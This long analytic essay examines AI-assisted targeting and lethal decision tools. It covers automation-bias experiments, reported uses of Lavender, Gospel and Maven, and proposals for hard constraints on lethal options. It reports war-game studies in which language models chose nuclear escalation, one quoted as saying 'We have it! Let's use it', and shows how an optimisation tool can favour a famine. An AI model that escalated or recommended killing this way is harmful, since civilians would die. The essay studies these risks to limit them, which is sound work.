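A reviewer can stop a tool's mistake only if he has evidence that did not come from the tool. If he looks up a name in the database that the software used, he will find the same error there. He also needs time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse, which a junior analyst lacks if his orders are to pass on every name above a certain score. He must also be able to refuse without being punished, because an officer who expects a reprimand for each target he rejects, but none for approving a wrong one, will soon start approving targets he should reject.

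Adding reviewers helps much less when they share their evidence. If a lawyer, an imagery specialist and a commander each notice 70 per cent of wrong targets, and miss the rest independently, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3³). If they all rely on one out-of-date record, the others will probably miss what the first misses, and they could approve as many as 30 per cent of the wrong targets.

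Under the last-resort view, the reviewer must check that the software has found the right man, and must also judge whether the man is liable to be killed and whether arresting him would be enough.

### Experiments with mistaken advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people acted as drone operators. Each participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to recall its mark. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

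When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. Their first answers had been right 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of the time. After a disagreement, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and 41.3 per cent in the second, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's responses gave no information about which answers were right.

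Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have been expected to discount a robot that disagreed half the time. But participants could hardly have noticed that it was guessing, because nobody told them which answers had been right. A robot that matched their 72 per cent accuracy and made its mistakes independently would have disagreed with them in about five of the 12 rounds (1 − 0.72² − 0.28² ≈ 0.40), and the random one disagreed in about six. Participants who thought the robot was as accurate as they were had no reason to prefer their own answers. Their mistake was to assume that it was good at the task, and an officer can easily make the same one if he never learns how past recommendations turned out.

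One mildly reassuring result was that participants were less likely to change their judgement when they had identified a target as civilian than when they had identified it as an enemy. But the participants were students and online volunteers, and the researchers had not tried to imitate military procedure.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; published in a journal in 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In some rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer in 23 per cent of those rounds. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling background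 and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in the technology. But much of the advice was correct, so these figures measure how much people relied on it, not how often they were wrong to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could confirm the answer from the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true.

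The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and concludes that people ignore good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is probably misleading. It should cover only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the paper counts 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). So many of the supposed rejections probably came from cadets whose first answer was already correct.

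The cadets' result is encouraging, though Kahn and colleagues admit that they can't prove training caused it. The cadets were volunteers in a classroom survey, and the public had taken the same survey three years earlier. The task also supplied independent evidence, which Holbrook's participants lacked.

Reviewers can follow a wrong recommendation even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to look less carefully at later images. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of the most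 experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. Human review can therefore get worse as a tool improves. If software is wrong about 10 names in 100 and reviewers catch six, four wrong names get through. If an improved version is wrong about five, but reviewers trust it more and catch only one, four still get through.

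People show the same weakness with recent AI models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Those who saw the model's suggestions adopted correct ones 77 per cent of the time and wrong ones 61 per cent of the time. People who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same pattern, which matters for how human review is designed.

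Advice can also change what people think is right. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing every civilian, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same effect.

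Some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that their first answer was unsatisfactory, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered again without advice. Still, the last-resort position relies on a reviewer to apply his own moral judgement to the machine's proposal. If half of trained cadets revise that judgement after one written message, the order in which an officer sees the proposal and the objections to it could determine whether someone is killed.

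None of these experiments put serving officers in front of a targeting system that an army uses.

### Lavender and Gospel

Much of the public argument about such systems is about two that Israel used in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender recommends people. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination with little human oversight. He based the investigation on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers whom he did not name.

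According to the officers' claims in Fortune (2024), Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The officers said the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, although the army knew that the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one officer said he had been a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Fortune could not verify the account.

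The army denied much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also told the Guardian that Lavender was merely a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army used no AI system to identify terrorists. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the first accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

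The army's statement and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the statement describes a rule and the officers described what they did. The army has published less about its practice than about its rules. In November 2023 the army said on its website that Gospel produced targets quickly, and that a goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That goal is worrying if anyone judges analysts by it, since every recommendation they rejected would count as a failure.

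If the officers' figures are right, a tenth of the list, or 3,700 people, were wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male would catch only the women among them. One Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was not feasible. But an army that reviews targets in seconds has chosen to attack faster than its staff can check them. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over nine weeks. An hour may be too little for such a decision, but it is 180 times as long as 20 seconds.

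+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* points out that Israel's AI targeting systems rank people and places by how likely they are to be linked to militant groups, and are not autonomous weapons. The score is a claim about identity, and somebody still has to decide that a score above, say, 70 is grounds for bombing a man's house. If a commander lowers the threshold to 60, the same software will produce a longer list without any new evidence against anyone on it.

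A person can also be linked to a militant group without having a combat role. Fortune reports that the system's training data included some civil defence workers. Even a score that identified every member of Hamas perfectly would not show who fought, who planned attacks and who only did office work. Under the Red Cross guidance, that difference can decide whether soldiers may attack a member, so an officer who confirms the identification has not yet reviewed the recommendation to kill.

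### Maven and the school in Minab

The American system, Maven Smart System, is better documented. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir builds the system. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior American officials said the Pentagon had relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

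The role of language models is less certain. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven, and that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that the model drafted legal justifications for strikes. If so, the lawyer who should have reviewed a strike independently may have started from the model's argument. The Brennan Center notes that the military also reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Maduro. These accounts do not establish what the model contributed to any particular strike.

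American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

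The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite pictures showed the site walled off by 2017, with a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

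The site then went through the usual stages of review, which can involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Staff had used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from any such team looked at the site, and the officials could not say whether that check would have saved the school.

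Reviewers at Minab thus lacked independent evidence and probably time. The published accounts do not show whether anyone doubted the target and felt unable to object. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that they also do not show that software chose a school on its own. People had misidentified the site years earlier. The high ranking might have made military sense for a real naval headquarters, so a better ranking method would not have saved the children; someone needed to look at a recent photograph of the site.

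Two official inquiries have examined the strike. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The mission's report is public but not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March. In October, Pentagon leaders were planning to withhold the report until after November's congressional elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the Pentagon releases it, the claim that staff relied too much on Maven rests on the accounts of people whom outsiders cannot question.

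### What software could improve

People also kill the wrong targets when no machine has recommended it. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The passengers would have lived if the crew had accepted it.

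Software can also save labour. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. A commander could use the hours saved to check each target more thoroughly. At Minab, the pressure to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day seems to have used up those hours.

The best use of such software may be to look for reasons not to strike. After Minab, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, though no independent source has confirmed this. Such a tool might have connected the analyst's 2019 note with the entry in the targeting database. Automation bias would also do less harm here, because an officer who wrongly trusts a warning usually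 delays a strike. People can still die because of that delay if the target is about to attack.

A program could list less harmful options for each target, such as waiting until a building is empty or arresting a man on his way to work. It would offer only the kinds of option someone had included, but a tired officer might not have thought of them.

Software can also log what each person saw, when they saw it and what they approved. Such a log would have helped the Church Committee find out who had authorised the plots against Castro. It helps only if someone independent can read it, and the delay over the Minab report suggests that governments will resist such access when the record is embarrassing.

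### Who is responsible for an approved killing

Suppose the ministry's software recommends killing the preacher, an officer signs the order, and the preacher turns out to have had nothing to do with any violence. Someone wrote the rule that gives charismatic leaders a high score. An analyst recorded the preacher as charismatic based on second-hand reports, a company sold the ministry the software, and a commander gave the officer one minute to review each name. Each of these people can truthfully say that the killing would not have happened without the others.

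The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued that officials do not escape personal responsibility merely because many others contributed. Adding more people does not by itself reduce each person's blame. One can still ask what each official knew, should have found out and could have changed.

At Minab, Palantir and some of Central Command's staff could each believe that checking the data was the other's job. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts say that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. But some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale information. The contract may settle who pays damages, but a company that learns its customers are relying on a safeguard that does not exist should at least tell them.

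Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, Military Times reports. That is true, because software cannot be blamed for anything, but it leaves open which humans were to blame. The people who demanded so many targets in a day and those who cut the civilian-protection teams had more control over the quality of the review than an officer near the end of the chain. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior officers are at fault if they issue standing orders for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

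A modeller's share of the responsibility depends on what he told users and what he could foresee. Wildman and Sosis warned that nobody had tested their results against real groups, so an official who used them to choose targets would have ignored the warning. A programmer who builds the same rule into a targeting tool, knowing how the ministry will use it, cannot defend himself by pointing to that warning.

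The officer's signature proves that he approved the killing, but not what evidence he had, how long he spent on it or whether he was free to refuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system he had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The European Court of Human Rights avoided this in the Gibraltar case by blaming the planners instead of the soldiers. But an officer is at fault if he knows he can't check a name in the time allowed and signs anyway, because he has chosen to risk killing someone who is not liable to be killed.

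Commanders could learn a good deal from how often reviewers reject names. If about 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent, they are approving at least nine out of ten wrong names, even if every rejection is correct. A commander who has seen those figures and leaves the procedure unchanged cannot blame the officers who approved the names.

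## When the recommended action is a catastrophe

An officer who approves a wrong name may kill an innocent man and the people near him. Wildman's other disturbing result is that an ecological disaster could return a secular society to religion. Anyone who acted on it by causing such a disaster would harm nearly everyone in the country. Wildman told Samuel that this thought keeps him up at night.

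His team had simulated how populations move between belief and disbelief in the supernatural. Secularisation depended on four conditions: enough money and food, freedom to choose one's beliefs, education, and a welcoming attitude to diversity. One setting represented disasters such as pandemics, environmental collapse and nuclear war. When the researchers raised it, wellbeing, security and education fell, and belief recovered. In one run, secular people became the majority after about 400 simulated years. The researchers then added a disaster large enough to damage civilisation, and believers eventually regained the majority.

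The team was studying when secular societies last and when they revert, so a reader has to supply the aim, as with the 2011 model. But here suffering is the means, because a disaster that left everyone secure and well educated would not have changed what they believed. The Prindle Institute thinks that very few situations, if any, could justify causing such a disaster. Shults defended continuing this kind of work by telling Samuel that others will do it anyway, and less openly. The institute rejects that defence because people are responsible for what they do, even if somebody else would have done it.

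### Why an optimisation tool can favour disaster

Imagine a government that wants more of its citizens to attend worship and asks an optimisation tool to choose between two policies. The objective is the rise in attendance, in percentage points, minus *w* points for each death. With invented numbers, the scores are:

Fund places of worship: 3 − (0 × *w*) = 3

Destroy the harvest: 30 − (200,000 × *w*)

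If nobody thought to include deaths, *w* is zero and the famine wins 30 to 3. Leaving a harm out of an objective has the same effect as deciding it doesn't matter. Including it may not be enough. At *w* = 0.0001 the famine still scores 10, and it loses only when *w* is above 0.000135. Even then, a policy with a larger effect on attendance could outweigh the penalty, which is a reason to exclude such options from the software altogether.

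Extreme actions also tend to move the measured variable most. If attendance rises by half a point for every 1 per cent fall in incomes, a tool that can set the size of the fall to maximise attendance will select the largest one allowed, because the relationship is linear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that software optimising a quantity that depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. One of those others may be something people care about, which in this example is the number of people left alive.

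The evidence is usually weakest at these extremes. Researchers can study worship during ordinary recessions, but few countries have lost half their income in a year. Wildman's team compared its simulation with four experts' estimates of belief in Norway from 1900 to 2020, when Norway suffered no collapse as large as the simulated one.

### Whether the difference is only one of size

Someone who adds up lives would see a famine that kills 200,000 people only as a very large number of deaths, but the worst disasters may need separate treatment. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also prevent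 all the generations that might have followed.

On the last-resort view, killing a man who directs bombings differs in kind from starving a population. The bomber may be liable to be killed, but the people who starve are not, so the famine could be defended only as a lesser evil. A harmless preacher is not liable either, but an official can avoid killing him by checking what he has done, whereas checking could not make a whole population liable.

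Deaths from a mistaken killing and from a nuclear war are both irreversible, but a government can still learn from the killing. A court can investigate, the family can receive compensation, and officials can stop the programme before anyone else dies. After a nuclear war there may be no court and no government. Analysts also cannot build a record of past catastrophes and compare the successes with the failures, as Johnston did for attempts on insurgent leaders.

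Small errors matter more, too. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be the larger worry:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analyst puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the analyst's figure. American physicists made a serious error of this kind in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

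### A small chance of preventing something worse

A catastrophe might seem justified if it could prevent a larger one. Consider a forecast that a famine killing a million people would slightly lower the risk of a war that would kill all eight billion. The famine would save as many lives as it takes, in expectation, if it lowered that risk by 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 8,000. If the forecast reduction is one in 5,000, the famine would kill one million people and save an expected 1.6 million, so it is the better choice when judged only by expected deaths.

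The required reduction becomes far smaller if future people count. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, which would lower the break-even point to one in ten billion. He was arguing for more effort to prevent extinction and did not propose causing disasters, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

The most practical objection is that nobody could know whether the famine would lower or raise the risk of war, since hungry countries may be more likely to fight. If the famine added a one-in-5,000 chance of war, that added risk would kill an expected 1.6 million people, on top of the million killed by the famine itself. Records could not settle the question, because if the risk of such a war were about 1 per cent per crisis, an analyst would need some 1.9 million crises with a famine, and as many without one, to detect a difference that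 small.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to act on tiny probabilities, even known ones. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed man asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward, obtained by magic. The passer-by thinks this is almost certainly false. But however small a chance he gives it, the man can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An official who relies only on expected value can be manipulated in the same way.

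One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, a risk such a man ignores. But that limit would not exclude the famine, because its supposed benefit has a probability of one in 5,000. The limit could also be dangerous elsewhere, since a government that ignored 10,000 independent risks of one in 20,000 each would have about a 39 per cent chance of suffering at least one.

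"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Someone who is certain to save a million lives is offered a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million instead. Further exchanges follow, each lowering the chance by a hundredth of its value and multiplying the number saved by ten. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 1,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000. To avoid that outcome, one must at some point refuse a benefit ten times as large because it is slightly less likely, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

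The paradox assumes known probabilities, but those of the famine are not known. It also concerns choices between ways of saving people, whereas the famine would first kill a million people who are not liable to be harmed. A threshold deontologist who requires near certainty would reject the famine simply because that certainty is missing.

Governments have occasionally caused disasters on purpose. In June 1938 Chinese Nationalist troops broke the dikes of the Yellow River to stop the advancing Japanese army. The flood covered farmland in three provinces and, by many estimates, killed several hundred thousand people, nearly all of them Chinese civilians. Historians disagree about how long it delayed the Japanese, but they took Wuhan, the city the Nationalists hoped to protect, that October. Engineers did not return the river to its old course until 1947. The commanders had much better evidence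 of danger than a simulation could give, since the invading army was already there, and they still caused enormous harm for a doubtful military gain.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders in invented crises, because they cannot watch a model advise a president in a real nuclear one. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Some nations had conflicting goals, and all chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation.

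GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions, depending on the scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions, and one output included the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

The study also contains a small example of a misleading objective. Rivera and colleagues scored a nuclear action at 60 points, other violence at 28 and non-violent escalation at 12. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violence, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 despite occasional nuclear strikes, partly because it took only about a third as many actions. Someone picking the model with the lowest score would have picked one that used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and all five models are now old.

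Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which two nuclear powers faced each other. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

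In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. This figure probably overstates how often a side used a nuclear weapon, because it includes two higher options that only threaten or prepare an attack on cities. The table gives the results by model, for 14 appearances each.

| Model | Reached "tactical use" or higher | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
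|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions short of all-out war, but they were so extreme that an accident could escalate them into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

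GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A buyer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much more restrained than it was. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the scoring did not count dead civilians, the same omission that made the famine look attractive. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the prompt stated that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". The prompt alone did not settle the outcome, since Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Its written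 reasoning was that acting on faulty intelligence might start the war it was trying to prevent.

Games like these can show that a model will choose a nuclear option under some conditions, which is useful to know before relying on its advice, but they can't show how often it would do so in a real crisis. Payne's games had no human players, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. He does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found earlier models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in Payne's games also played leaders whose choices took effect at once, whereas a person can refuse an adviser's recommendation.

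Benjamin Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice in 2025, when they gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios. The recommendations varied considerably by model and by country, and were often less aggressive for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. A leader who consulted only one model would not see how much the advice depended on the choice of model.

### Promises of human control

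Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined either statement.

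American legislators have tried to make the promise binding. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill, mentioned by Rivera and colleagues, that would have required human oversight of nuclear launches. Congress did not pass it, but included a weaker statement of policy in the defence act for 2025. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. As of 2026 the international pledges are still political promises, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them.

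The pledges also allow advice from a machine. A president who ordered a launch because a program recommended it would keep Biden and Xi's promise, since a human would have decided. The 2022 pledge goes further by covering the information behind the decision, but "involvement" could mean as little as an officer forwarding the program's assessment.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov doubted the report because the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. If one system supplies the warning, the assessment of the enemy and the list of responses, a leader can have full control of the decision but no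 independent reason to reject what the system recommends.

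## How to build limits on lethal options into analytic tools

A leader cannot unthinkingly approve a recommendation to kill if his software never makes one. Programmers can prevent such recommendations in two main ways. They can subtract a penalty from an option's score for every expected death, or they can use a hard constraint, which removes the option before the software scores anything. The two methods often lead to the same choice, but they differ when a limit matters most, which is when someone forecasts a benefit so large that it outweighs the penalty.

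### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose a ministry's optimisation tool compares three ways of dealing with the preacher of a violent sect: exposing his hypocrisy, arresting him or killing him. The table gives invented forecasts of how much each option would reduce violence, in points, and how many people it would kill. For the arrest, 0.2 expected deaths could mean a one-in-five chance that somebody dies in the raid.

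| Option | Violence reduced | Expected deaths | Score at 1 point per death | Score at 10 points per death | Score at 10 points per death, benefits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose his hypocrisy | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Arrest him | 55 | 0.2 | 54.8 | 53 | 548 |
| Kill him | 70 | 3 | 67 | 40 | 670 |

With a penalty of 1 point per death, killing wins with 67. Raising the penalty to 10 makes arrest win with 53. But if an analyst later decides that the sect is ten times as dangerous and multiplies every benefit by ten, killing wins again, by 670 to 548. The analyst may be right about the danger or may have exaggerated it to get the answer he wanted, and the tool can't distinguish between the two.

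A bigger penalty does not fix this. Let *w* be the penalty per death. Killing and arrest tie when 70 − 3*w* = 55 − 0.2*w*, or *w* is about 5.4. Arrest and exposure tie when 55 − 0.2*w* = 40, or *w* is 75. The tool therefore selects arrest only if the penalty is between about 5.4 and 75. Above 75, the penalty for even the small risk of a death in the raid outweighs arrest's extra benefit over exposure. Both limits move in proportion to the forecast benefits, so the programmer would have to guess in advance how large the forecasts will be.

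If a hard constraint removes killing from the options, arrest ranks first in all three scoring columns. Killing stays excluded even if the analyst multiplies its benefits by a thousand.

The constraint binds only the software, so a sniper who sees a militia leader preparing a massacre can still fire without consulting an optimisation tool. A consequentialist will object that the constraint gives up a real benefit if the sect really is ten times as dangerous. That objection is stronger against a rule that binds people in every situation. Someone can support the constraint without believing that all killing is wrong, as long as they think exaggerated forecasts are more common than emergencies in which only a ranking would reveal that somebody must die.

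### Lethal options under other names

A constraint that bans options labelled "killing" is easy to get round, even by accident. Suppose the police are guarding the preacher against a rival sect that wants him dead. An analyst adds the option of withdrawing the guards, with a forecast of 65 points and 3 deaths. With 1 point deducted per death, it scores 62, more than arrest. The tool has again selected an option in which the preacher is killed, this time by the rival sect.

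The constraint therefore has to cover foreseeable deaths, whatever the option is called and whoever does the killing. Excluding every option with a risk of death would be too broad, because it would rule out most real policies. It would also rule out the arrest, so the tool would recommend exposing the preacher's hypocrisy, which reduces violence by 15 points less.

One useful test is for an analyst to rerun the forecast on the assumption that everyone survives, to see whether an option's benefit depends on somebody dying. If the preacher loses his guards but survives, he goes on preaching, and most of the 65 points disappear. The 55 points from arresting him remain, because he is still in prison. The programmer can then exclude options whose benefit disappears.

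That test would still allow the famine that drives people back to worship, because hunger produces the effect and the deaths are incidental. The tool therefore also needs a limit on expected deaths from any cause. A limit of 0.5 would allow the arrest but exclude the killing, the loss of the guards and the famine. Choosing the limit is a moral judgement, but past operations can inform it. A police force whose raids have killed one person per thousand raids should set its limit far below 0.5 and ask why this raid is so dangerous.

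Errors in the estimates can let lethal operations past the limit. Suppose an analyst lists 20 covert operations, each of which would kill one person on average, and his estimates of the deaths have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each operation has about a 16 per cent chance of an estimate below the limit of 0.5, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or about 97 per cent. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. The programmer can reduce the problem by applying the limit to the top of each estimate's range, which also excludes poorly understood operations.

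Planners can also get around a limit on expected deaths by dividing a dangerous operation into pieces. Three raids with 0.4 expected deaths each would pass separately, although together they would kill 1.2 people on average. The limit should therefore apply to the whole plan.

Sometimes no option on the list will meet the constraint. Some optimisation packages can then work out how little the constraint must be loosened to make a solution possible. That is helpful when scheduling trains, but here it would defeat the purpose of the constraint. The tool should instead report that it has found no acceptable option. The list should also always include "take no action", with its own forecast.

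Limits on lethal options are harder to build when a language model writes the options. In the war games that Rivera and colleagues ran, each nation chose from 27 fixed actions, so a programmer could have deleted the lethal ones. A model that answers in ordinary prose can propose anything, including "allow local rivalries to take their course". A second program would have to check whether each proposal would foreseeably kill somebody, and it would sometimes be wrong. A ministry that wants a dependable limit has good reason to keep its list of options short and fixed.

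### Whether to show what the ban costs

Optimisation software often reports how much the best score would improve if the user relaxed a constraint, a figure economists call a shadow price. Before any penalty, killing the preacher would reduce violence by 70 points and arresting him by 55, so the software could report that the ban lowers the best score by 70 − 55 = 15 points. An official who reads that knows the tool would have recommended killing the preacher without the ban, so the report still conveys the recommendation that the ban was meant to block.

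There are decent reasons to show the figure anyway. People who impose a limit should know what they are giving up, especially if others will bear the loss. The figure can also reveal a badly written constraint. If a programmer has set the limit on deaths at zero, the tool excludes the arrest, and the report will show a loss of 55 − 40 = 15 points from a mistake that somebody ought to correct. If the report omits the figure, officials who suspect concealment may also run the comparison themselves, with less care.

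But calling the 15 points a "cost" assumes that the killing would work. If the forecasts for killing and arrest have independent errors with standard deviations of 25 and 10 points, there is about a 29 per cent chance that arrest would reduce violence more than killing, and the ban would then sacrifice nothing. The true chance is probably higher, because an option that ranks first is usually overrated. A single figure of 15 shows none of this. It also puts pressure on an officer who has to decide that day. The cadets' changes to their moral choices after one message suggest that some officers would give way. Someone who holds the absolute view has the more basic objection that the software must score the preacher's death to produce the figure.

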